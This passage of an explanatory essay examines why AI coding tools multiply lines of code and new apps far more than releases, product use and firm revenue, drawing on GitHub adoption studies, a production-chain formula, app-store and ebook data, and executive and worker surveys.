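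They then matched each adopter to a developer who had never adopted any of the tools, had opened a pull request on the same date (or in the same week) one year earlier, and had been making a similar number of commits in the weeks before. They went back a year because many developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and including them in the comparison group would have hidden part of the effect. For each pair, the researchers compared how much the two developers' weekly output changed from its earlier average. An autonomous agent produces nothing before its owner adopts it, so they measured the agent's output as a percentage of the owner's earlier output.

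The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, because the first weeks include a burst of experimenting. The last column is for Docker, a tool without AI that the researchers used as a comparison. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% | +183% |
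| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% | +12% |

With all the tools combined, developers changed 17 times as many lines of code and made about 180% more commits, but they worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases. These totals add effects measured on different groups of people in different years, so they don't describe any actual developer. The 30% also leaves out any effect of autonomous agents, because the researchers could not separate an agent's contribution to a release from its owner's.

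The results behind the 20% figure for interactive agents vary widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 38% among people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, but by about 1% or less among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Developers who choose different tools may also differ in other ways, so these results can't be used to rank the tools.

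GitHub-wide totals follow the same pattern. In early 2025, merged pull requests and new projects both rose above their earlier trends, and pull requests rose more.

### Checks on the estimates

People often pick up a new tool just as they are about to get busy, and a researcher could mistake the busy spell for an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues have several reasons to think this isn't the main explanation for the gains they measure. Adopters and their matches followed the same trend before adoption. The 36% rise in commits from autocomplete is not far from the 26% rise in completed tasks in randomised field experiments with Copilot. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, months after they had started, which suggests that better models caused the jump.

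The researchers also ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. People who bought the GitHub Pro subscription were briefly more active, while Docker users ended up with 23% more commits. Because Docker itself may make people more productive, the researchers treat 23% as the most that busy spells could contribute. Interactive agents raised commits by much more, 109%.

This check works well for agents but poorly for autocomplete. The Docker column above resembles the autocomplete column, with a huge rise in lines of code, a modest rise in commits and about a tenth more releases. Docker writes no code but shows the same shrinking pattern, perhaps because someone starting a project adds many files long before publishing anything. The pattern in the autocomplete column is therefore weaker evidence for the weak-link idea than it first appears.

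The averages also give light users as much weight as heavy ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. In the real data, the most active tenth of developers saved 12% more commits with interactive agents and published no more releases than before. These developers write the most code, so total output must have risen much less than the headline percentages.

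AI-written code tends to be long-winded, which inflates line counts. Some of the drop in gains between lines and commits may therefore reflect padding rather than lost useful work. Padding cannot explain why the gains shrink further from commits to projects and releases.

The release estimate covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting a tool, because the researchers needed an earlier figure for comparison. That leaves out most of the sample and everyone who was about to publish a first program. Demirer and colleagues also excluded tools aimed mainly at people who don't code, such as Replit and Lovable. Amateurs using such tools are a likely source of the boom in iPhone apps, so the study may understate how much AI has added to the number of new products, and it provides little evidence about people with a good idea but no training.

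Finally, the study covers only public code. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers' method found about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, but captured 73% of those people's use. Nearly all the agent data come from 2025, and the increase in releases built up slowly over the 30 weeks, so a longer study with current models could find a larger increase.

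### A formula for the loss at each step

Demirer and colleagues then estimated how strongly each step holds back the next. In their model, a step combines the output of the previous step, *x*, with the effort that people or tools put in at this step, *e*. The result is [α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*e*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where α is the weight on the previous step. If *x* grows by a factor *A* while *e* stays the same, dividing the new result by the old one gives

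output gain = [θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

- *A* is the growth in the previous step's output. If there is twice as much code, *A* is 2.
- θ (theta) measures how much this step depends on the previous one. When the previous step's output grows by 1%, this step's output grows by about θ%.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more output from the previous step makes up for a lack of effort at this one. Below 1, the two are complements and each is needed. At zero they would be like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels.
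- ρ (rho) is only σ rewritten in the form that the equation needs.

The researchers fitted the formula to autocomplete alone because it helps only with the first step, writing code. They assumed that θ and σ are the same at every step. The values that best reproduced the measured effects were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as much code, and 3.28^(−3) is 0.028. The bracket is therefore 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25, or 0.271. Since 0.271^(−1/3) is 1.54, 3.28 times as much code leads to 1.54 times as many files. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives 1.30 for commits, and each later row of the table repeats this step. The last two columns use the same formula for cases that nobody has measured.

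| Step | Measured for autocomplete | Formula | Unlimited code | Pull requests doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 (starting value) | unlimited | |
| Files | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 | |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 | |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.095 | 1.25 |

If code were free and unlimited, *A*^ρ would be zero, but the gain at each step would still be finite, and releases would rise by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete had already brought 9 of those percentage points, so in this model an even faster code generator could add almost nothing. A tool that only doubled the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, because its gain would pass through just two more steps.

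These results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 1 instead of 0.25, with θ unchanged, the same increase in code would raise releases by 33%, and there would be no ceiling.

The formula also holds human effort fixed at every later step, so it leaves out the hours that Mira, the developer of choir apps, saved on coding and spent making more apps. Demirer and colleagues made this simplification because the full problem, in which developers rearrange their time, has no neat solution. The real developers could rearrange theirs, so the fitted σ probably reflects both the difficulty of replacing human effort and the effect of people moving that effort around.

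The fit is close, but two adjustable numbers had to match only five measurements, and those measurements look a lot like Docker's. The researchers call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have found the true production function. Speeding up one necessary step has a limited effect on the whole for any σ below 1, but the 9.5% figure is much less certain.

### Review, testing and store approval

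The fixed effort in the formula includes reviewing pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests.

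By April 2026, each developer was opening twice as many pull requests and the company 3.1 times as many, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to read. They handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Among changes that people reviewed, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than others of the same size.

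Review became a bottleneck, but code kept moving because the company routed much of the work around review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but reversals are a crude measure that misses unnoticed faults and code that is hard to maintain. As He and colleagues point out, the company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for coding tools.

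The next part is testing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) interprets the GitHub results as a bottleneck moving from writing code to review, testing and release. It cites a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered changes faster but had less stable software. The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability, but one would expect instability if teams wrote more code without testing it more.

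An iPhone app also needs Apple's approval. In Stanford Law School's *When Claude Code Meets Apple’s App Store*, a developer says approval requires accurate privacy disclosures, compliance with security standards, acceptable performance and accessibility, and a design that passes Apple's human reviewers. The developer argues that Claude Code quickly produces screens and routine code, but that a person still has to check how the app handles data and put the submission together. Someone who has never learned to write iPhone apps may also be unable to spot mistakes in the code. This is one developer's opinion, without figures. Since the number of new apps has doubled anyway, approval probably slows individual projects more than it limits the total.

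### Judging what to build

Before any of these steps, somebody has to decide what the program should do. AI can offer suggestions, but the best trial of such advice found it helped only some people. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group got access to an AI assistant for business advice, and the outcomes were revenue and profit.

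Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse with it. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. The assistant gave owners more ideas, but they still had to judge which were good.

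The trial is only indirect evidence about apps, because it studied small businesses rather than software companies and used an assistant several generations older than today's models, which may give better advice. But someone choosing among ten app ideas from a chatbot faces much the same problem as the Kenyan owners, and the trial suggests that more ideas can leave people with poor judgment worse off.

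In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a good idea themselves. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique gives. The test covered a single, very difficult invention, so it doesn't show that models are bad at inventing in general.

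Models have done much better when someone else has set the goal. For example, the agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture were given the exact statement to prove, whereas the maker of a new consumer app has no precise statement of what people want.

Faster coding can make up for some bad judgement, because a developer can build several programs and see which one succeeds. Suppose one idea in twenty would find an audience and a developer can't tell which. Building two a year gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, and building ten gives about 40%. But this helps only if the developer can also find out with little effort whether people want each program. If the developer has to recruit testers, answer complaints and improve every version, ten attempts take far more human effort than two, and that work replaces coding as the main limit.

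### Agents in the later steps

The loss may shrink as agents take over more of the process. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, but interactive agents can also summarise changes and prepare them for review, and autonomous agents open pull requests themselves. The GitHub data may already show this effect. Interactive agents brought 8.4 times as much code, from which the formula fitted to autocomplete predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the measured increases were 109% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents help at several steps, which is plausible, although the formula could also be wrong. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% and commits by only 34%, which the formula cannot produce if these agents help only with writing code.

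Agents' code may also need less checking than reviewers fear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 15.4% of agents' merged pull requests needed human feedback or corrections before merging. That figure leaves out rejected pull requests, and agents do best on simple, low-risk changes such as documentation. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% lower than the rate for human commits. Developers may give agents safer jobs or check their work less closely, so these figures don't show that human review is unnecessary, but they are evidence against the view that agents fill projects with faulty code that people must later undo.

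How much the loss shrinks depends on whether agents can help with the last step, turning a finished project into a release. Based on the fitted values, if AI doubled the output of every earlier step, releases would rise by 43%. Even unlimited output from those steps would raise releases by only 59%. If AI also doubled what people can do at the last step, releases would double.

OpenAI sees a similar risk in its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents are taking on more complex research tasks, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI warns that the tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up a growing share of its researchers' work.

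## Why do so few new products win a large audience?

Slow review, testing and approval can explain why developers release far less than they write, but not why twice as many new iPhone apps attracted no more use than before, since those apps had already passed every step. Demirer and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The extra apps may be mostly worse, because developers still have to polish a product and adapt it to its users, or they may be no worse but users have no more attention to give them. The marketplace data fit both explanations equally well.

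### Limited attention

Suppose an app store has 50 habit trackers and shows ten of them on the first screen of search results. If developers publish 50 more of the same quality, the first screen still shows ten, and anyone who wants a habit tracker still installs one. Total use stays the same, so average use per app halves and more apps end up with almost no audience, as would also happen if the new apps were worthless.

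Developers can buy visibility with advertising, but few can afford much of it. The median iPhone app earns $0.42 from each download in its first 60 days, according to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026). An established app that earns several times as much per download can outbid an equally good new app for ads.

RevenueCat sells software that manages subscriptions inside apps and, according to PPC Land (2026), handles about a fifth of the world's subscription app revenue. The company benefits when more developers sell subscriptions, but many of its findings would discourage a newcomer. Its data cover more than 115,000 apps but exclude those below a minimum size, so they are a poor guide to complete failures.

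Developers launched about 2,000 subscription apps in January 2022 and more than 14,700 in January 2026. Yet apps launched in 2025 or later earned only 3% of subscription revenue that month, while apps from before 2020 earned 69%. The newer apps had been on sale for about a year at most, so their share will probably grow.

New apps may also be too alike. Brown describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from GPT-4. Readers enjoyed these writers' stories more, but the stories resembled each other more than those of writers who worked alone. If thousands of developers ask the same few models what to build, they may build similar apps and compete for the same users, though an experiment on short stories is only indirect evidence for this.

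Limited attention can't be the whole explanation, because many people find an app, pay for it and then leave. In RevenueCat's survey of people who cancelled subscriptions on Google Play, 25 to 45% gave cost as the reason, depending on the type of app, and 26 to 40% said they did not use the app enough. For most types, only 3 to 7% blamed technical faults. The survey leaves out apps that nobody found.

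### Saturated demand

People may already have the software they want. *Are we in a software bubble?* (bystam, 2026) lists the programs a developer uses at work and at home, including Slack, Google Docs, Chrome, Spotify, Netflix, WhatsApp and YouTube. The only important addition to the list since 2016 is LLM tools, whereas most of the other products either launched or got past their early stages in the decade before.

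The economics writer Noah Smith suggests in *How much more software do we really need?* that software as we know it may be a mature industry, like steelmaking. In the early days of the smartphone, he heard about a good new app every couple of weeks, but he had heard of only one of the apps behind the recent surge. Smith thinks coding agents are a killer application, and expects them to bring improvements through new kinds of software rather than a better Facebook or Amazon.

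bystam's list is weak evidence because it is one person's and leaves out TikTok, which passed a billion monthly users in 2021. But it does show that new mass-market programs were already rare for several years before coding agents existed. If such programs are still rare now that code takes less work to write, that work may never have been what limited them.

The evidence on whether the app market is saturated is mixed. PPC Land cites figures from Adjust, a firm that measures app marketing, showing that worldwide installations rose 10% in 2025 and consumer spending rose 10.6% to $167 billion. That growth does not look like saturation, but the median price of a yearly subscription also rose 10%, from $31.60 to $34.80, so higher prices may account for some of the extra spending. Sensor Tower, which counted only the App Store, found that downloads rose just 3%.

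A more basic objection is that people can't list products they would want but that nobody has invented yet. Few accountants in 1978 asked for an electronic spreadsheet. Saturation is also more likely among office workers in rich countries than elsewhere. Brown gives the example of FarmerChat, an AI adviser for small farmers from the organisation Digital Green, which has nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries. In a survey of 450 Kenyan farmers, 83% said they had never used a service like it.

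### General assistants that do the job already

Someone who wants a revision plan for an exam can ask ChatGPT, which they already have, so a study app has to be good enough to justify finding it, installing it and perhaps paying for it. If most specialised apps aren't that much better than general assistants, people will use the assistants instead.

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students by subscription, is the clearest case of a product losing its audience this way. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported revenue of $78 million, 42% less than a year earlier. It said fewer visits to its site had led to fewer subscribers and less advertising revenue. A year later, quarterly revenue had fallen another 40%, to $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Chegg had lost about two thirds of its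 quarterly revenue in two years.

Chegg's decline does not prove that students moved to ChatGPT. Chegg sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI summaries at the top of search results kept students from clicking through to its site. If that is right, those students got their answers from an LLM without choosing an assistant over Chegg. The company was also cutting costs and shifting towards job training, which may have further reduced its revenue from students.

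Chegg is also an old product that lost customers, while the puzzle is about new products that never gained any. Some new products may never have been built because their would-be founders saw what happened to Chegg, and no count can include them. Absorption also can't explain why new games find few players, since a chatbot is a poor substitute for a game. FarmerChat shows that a specialised assistant can still win users, in this case people the general assistants had apparently not reached.

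### Established products that add AI

A company with millions of users can add an LLM to an existing product. Its users benefit without adopting anything new, and the number of new apps doesn't change. Westenberg, in *AI twitter's favourite lie*, expects most people to get AI this way, through smarter search and better suggestions in familiar tools.

The large share of revenue that goes to apps from before 2020 fits this account. Eric Crowley of the investment bank GP Bullhound makes two observations in RevenueCat's report that also fit it, that consumers default to the leading app in each category and that these leaders' revenue is growing more than three times as fast as their competitors'. But older apps would lead in any case because they have had years to build an audience, and neither figure shows that AI features helped them.

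Few people have noticed their usual software getting much better. Smith saw no wave of new features from Amazon or Meta, and no sign that their sites had become faster or more reliable. Goedecke offers three reasons but stresses that they are speculation. Large companies often already have all the visible features they want, so it is unclear what many new features in Gmail would be. Their existing features also make the code hard to change, even for good coding agents. And many improvements, such as compatibility with a large customer's systems, are invisible to most users.

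If Goedecke is right about Gmail, established products aren't delivering much new benefit, for a reason close to saturation. Incumbency would then explain why newcomers can't displace Gmail but not where the productivity gains went.

### Cancellations and running costs

About 27% of the apps in RevenueCat's data rely on AI for their main purpose. These include photo editors and prediction tools as well as products built on LLMs. The table compares the median AI app with the median of the others.

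| | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that lead to a purchase | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Revenue per paying user in the first year | $30.16 | $21.37 |
| Annual subscriptions still active after a year | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Monthly subscriptions still active after a year | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Subscriptions sold that are monthly | 59.8% | 26.2% |
| Subscriptions sold that are annual | 24.0% | 41.8% |

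People are more willing to try AI apps and pay more for them, but they are less likely to stay. AI apps lose 79 out of 100 annual subscribers, while other apps lose 69. RevenueCat's headline that AI apps lose subscribers 30% faster overstates this gap, because AI apps keep about 30% fewer subscribers but lose only 14% more.

On the other hand, AI apps sell mostly monthly plans, which people abandon more often on any app. Combining the retention rates with the mix of plans, including weekly ones, gives roughly 9 in 100 subscriptions still active after a year for AI apps, compared with 16 in 100 for other apps. This estimate is rough because it combines medians. At that rate, an AI app has to replace nearly all its paying users every year to stay the same size.

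AI apps also cost more to run. Serving one more user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but an app built on an LLM usually pays the model's provider for every request. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI app and 2.4% of them pay $10 a month, which brings in $24,000. If each of the other 97,600 costs 25 cents a month in model fees, they cost $24,400, and the app loses money even before salaries. The developer can restrict free use, but free users tell their friends about a product. RevenueCat found that apps requiring payment up front turned 10.7% of downloads into sales, compared with 2.1% for apps with a free version, so developers have a strong incentive to restrict free use.

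The retention figures may make AI apps look less useful than they are. RevenueCat tracks subscriptions, not people, so someone who cancels after a month and later returns still counts as a lost subscription. Among productivity apps, many of which use AI, 36% of people who cancel a monthly plan come back within a year, compared with 20% for all apps. These people may subscribe to AI apps only when they have a particular job to do, which would make a large, steady audience harder to build.

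Model fees have been falling, which should gradually ease the cost problem. Neither cost nor cancellations can explain the failure of new apps that contain no AI, such as a habit tracker that an agent wrote.

### Software that its makers keep

Some people build a program and never offer it to anyone else. Willison (2025) quotes the software researcher Geoffrey Litt, who argues that companies make one program for many customers because code is expensive. Litt expects that if code became a hundred times cheaper, people would own tools that fit their own needs and stop renting shared ones. Brown keeps seeing private copies of paid tools, which are an early form of this.

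Evidence on how common such software is remains poor. Smith cites an analysis by EntelligenceAI, a startup with data on more than 2,000 companies that use advanced AI coding tools. In that analysis, only 18% of the companies' spending on AI usage went into products that reached real users. The other 82% must include internal tools that employees use every day, as well as experiments, abandoned projects and waste, but the analysis does not give the share of each.

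Most people may not want to make software. Westenberg points out that people who want to manage a budget sign up for a product that works, and that a whole industry earns monthly fees from customers who would rather not build or configure anything. Crowley thinks 99% of consumers would rather pay $100 for an app than spend a month building one. Agents have cut that month to hours for simple programs, but the maker still has to notice when the program goes wrong. Most consumers also haven't heard that they can generate a small app, according to *Notes on AI apps in 2026* from a16z, the investment firm behind Moore's ranking.

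Programs that people make for themselves would add little to total software use, even if there were many of them. More than 35 million people a week use Codex or ChatGPT Work. If one in ten relied on a program they had made for themselves, there would be about 3.5 million such programs, roughly three times as many as the App Store now adds in a year. But with one user each, they would have fewer users in total than a single successful phone app.

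### Why books gained readers

Books had a similar surge in new releases earlier, and readers did benefit. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, find that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They sampled about 330,000 titles and measured each book's use by its number of ratings, adjusted for its age. They also ran the opening text of about 48,000 titles through an AI detector, which found almost no AI text in new books until 2022 but found it in more than 60% of them during 2025.

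Books containing AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written ones in the same category and month. Readers can still gain when the average book gets worse, because they don't pick books at random. If 1,000 books come out in a month, the hundredth best is in the top 10%. If 3,000 come out, the hundredth best is in the top 3.3%, so it may be better than before even if the average is slightly worse. Justified Posteriors' *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about the study, calls this taking more "shots on goal".

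Reimers and Waldfogel found this effect only in the middle of the market. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books gained popularity. So LLMs increased the number of moderately popular books but not the number of bestsellers, much as Goedecke found for small software projects.

To value the wider choice, the economists estimated how much consumer surplus readers would have lost if only the human-written books had existed. When new books are a small part of everything people could choose, their formula is approximately

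gain = 1/(1 − *w*)^(1 − *r*) − 1

- *w* is the AI books' share of all use of new books.
- *r* measures how readily readers swap one new book for another, from 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (the books are interchangeable).

Reimers and Waldfogel set *r* at 0.443, based on their own earlier research. They estimated a gain of 0.4% for books released in 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. A gain of 7.2% implies that *w* was about 0.12, which means AI books received only about an eighth of the use although they were more than half of the titles. The gain for 2025 would be 9.8% if *r* were 0.25, and 3.2% if it were 0.75.

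The estimate has also shrunk. Reimers and Waldfogel put the long-run gain at between 25% and 50% in their January 2026 version, but in the latest abstract they say only that consumer surplus rose modestly.

Apps may differ from books less than they seem to. In this model, a 7% gain in surplus corresponds to roughly 7% more total use. Demirer and colleagues describe the use of new phone apps as roughly stable between 2024 and 2025, but a 7% rise could easily go unnoticed in noisy monthly figures. The surge in new apps also began only in 2025, and in the first year of the surge in books the gain in surplus was only 0.4%. Reimers and Waldfogel also project each book's ratings to six years after release, while the app study stops at three months, so only the book study counts slow successes.

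Books and apps probably differ in other ways too. A reader who finishes a novel needs another one, but someone with a good calendar app may keep it for ten years, so a new app usually has to displace an old one. An LLM can write the whole text of a book, but an app also needs testing, approval and repairs when the phone's operating system changes.

Authors who were new or had sold little before were the most likely to use AI, and this accounts for most of the gap in ratings between books written with and without it. When the same author wrote both kinds, the gap was only 35 to 40% as large, and it narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of the growth in apps also seems to come from amateurs, so the average new app may do poorly more because its maker is inexperienced than because of the quality of code that agents write.

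### Which explanations the data can separate

High running costs and cancellations cannot be the main reason for flat use, because they apply only to apps that contain AI. Neither can private software, which explains why store counts miss some of the benefit but not why published apps found so few users.

The other explanations are harder to tell apart. If established apps keep most of the revenue, it could be because of satisfied users, the cost of advertising, or useful AI features in the older products. Chegg's accounts support absorption as the explanation for homework help, because students still need the help and now get it elsewhere. Nobody has published comparable evidence for most other categories, and the marketplace totals combine study aids with games.

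Data on apps also can't yet show whether new apps fail because they are poor or because they get little attention. The study of books could go further because it followed individual authors before and after they began using AI, and the app studies have not done this with developers. The best clue is that, in Goedecke's count, modest successes doubled in small directories, where a new add-on has few rivals, but not on Google Play. If software made with agents were uniformly poor, it should have failed in both.

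## Why do firms see less gain than their employees report?

Counts of new apps leave out the software that businesses build for themselves. The benefits of that software, and of companies' other uses of AI, should still appear in company results as higher sales per employee or better margins. So far, few executives have found such gains, although most respondents to business surveys say AI has made them personally more productive.

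### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text with LLMs. Yet 89% of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, the US research organisation NBER, puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%.

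The researchers defined labour productivity as sales per employee. By that measure, a company shows no gain if its staff write reports faster but sell no more.

A later survey found the same gap among a single group of respondents. In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in August, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's profit before interest and tax to AI. The 37% figure had hardly changed in a year, even though the share of large companies rolling out AI agents widely had risen from 27% to 40%. The models also improved a great deal over that year, so weak tools can't be the whole reason for the gap.

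The lowest figure comes from the research firm Gartner. Its report found that 3% of organisations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI, according to the TechRadar article *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026). That figure depends as much on how ambitious the goals were as on what AI achieved.

Yotzov and colleagues also asked for forecasts, and put the same questions to about 3,000 employees in the US.

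| Expected effect of AI over the next three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, US | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Employees, US | +0.9% | +0.5% |

American employees expect less of AI than their bosses do, so the gap between personal and company gains isn't simply due to employees being more optimistic than managers. Both groups find their own tasks easier, but neither expects the company to change much. Even the executives' forecast of 1.4% works out to less than half a percent a year.

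There is little reason to put much trust in the forecasts. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes another study that found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI.

### Perceived gains and revenue

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the gap more directly. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 financial executives at US companies and estimated the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and headcount, and subtracted the percentage change in headcount from the percentage change in revenue. For example, if AI adds 1% to a company's revenue and removes 0.5% of its jobs, revenue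 per employee rises by about 1.5%.

| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, firms with fewer than 500 employees | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Direct estimate, larger firms | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Implied by revenue and headcount, all firms | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The executives chose ranges such as 1 to 5%, which the researchers converted into single numbers, so the levels are rough. The gap remained when the researchers tried other conversions.

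Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably comes from a delay. Staff still spend much of their time experimenting and learning, and a better product takes a while to bring in more sales. Their evidence is that the direct estimates for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they compared. If they are right, executives notice an improvement about a year before it reaches revenue.

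The weakness of this argument is that the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. An executive who overrates AI's current effect will probably also expect revenue to catch up next year, so the same pattern could appear even if the extra gain did not exist. Developers in METR's study made a similar mistake when they thought AI had sped them up, though it had slowed them down. Asking the same companies at the end of 2026 what happened to their revenue would test the forecasts.

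A real productivity gain may also never show up in a firm's revenue. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition forces them all to cut their fees, clients benefit and executives are right that their staff produce more, but revenue per lawyer does not rise.

### The Danish payroll records

Both surveys depend on what executives believe. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026), first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, uses payroll records instead. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. Statistics Denmark then linked each worker's answers to their recorded pay and hours.

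The researchers compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for people who used chatbots and similar people who did not. Before the release, the two groups' pay had moved together.

The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for daily chatbot users, people who reported large gains, and people whose employers encouraged and invested in the tools. Hiring, employment and total wages did not change any differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

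Users in the Danish survey reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. Even if employers had passed on all of that saving as higher pay, the increase would have been only slightly larger than the smallest one the study can rule out, and the study can't rule out an increase half that size. So the study is strong evidence against a large effect on pay, but much weaker evidence that the time savings weren't real.

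Unchanged pay could also mean that employers kept the gain. The study can't test this because the company accounts available to the researchers end in 2022. Most executives in the other surveys don't report such a gain, but few of them would notice one this small.

Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Those who moved tended to take better-paid roles, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But these movers were too few to raise the average, and people who change jobs often get a pay rise anyway. The records also end in December 2024, before most companies had used a coding agent.

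### Where the saved time goes

Time savings that look large to one person can be small for an employer. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. About 37% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%. A typical company would therefore gain about 1.4% even if its staff turned every saved hour into extra work of the same value. Few executives could distinguish that gain from ordinary changes in sales.

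Suh and Oh found little sign that people used the time they saved to do extra work. They asked users to rate their current output, with 100 representing their output before AI. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, meaning the two were almost unrelated.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job, meaning breaks and idle time. They reason that a salaried employee with a fixed amount of work has little to gain from doing more. Users who saved more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even after the researchers controlled for changes in output. This benefits the employee but doesn't show up in the employer's accounts.

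The survey gives more support to a missing link between time and output than to the explanation that workers spend the saved time on leisure. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. For someone with 35 hours of active work in a 40-hour week, that is about 31 minutes a week, while a 3.8% time saving is about 80 minutes. On these numbers, leisure accounts for well under half of the saved time.

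The output scores are also doubtful. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of those blamed their own inexperience with the tools. Errors in people's guesses about their output and the time they saved push the correlation between the two towards zero. Average output could also have risen despite a correlation near zero, if the rise was unrelated to the time each person saved.

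Humlum and Vestergaard found something very different in Denmark, where 85% of chatbot users said they had moved saved time to other tasks and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. About 30% spent more time on the same task that AI had sped up. The difference may come from how the studies measured leisure. The Danish researchers asked people directly what they did with the saved time, and some may not have wanted to admit to resting in a survey from the national statistics office. The Korean researchers calculated leisure from the gap between total and active hours, which gives people less reason to misreport it.

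"Other tasks" can also mean work of little value, or work that AI created. Among the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Many teachers reported spending time detecting homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots.

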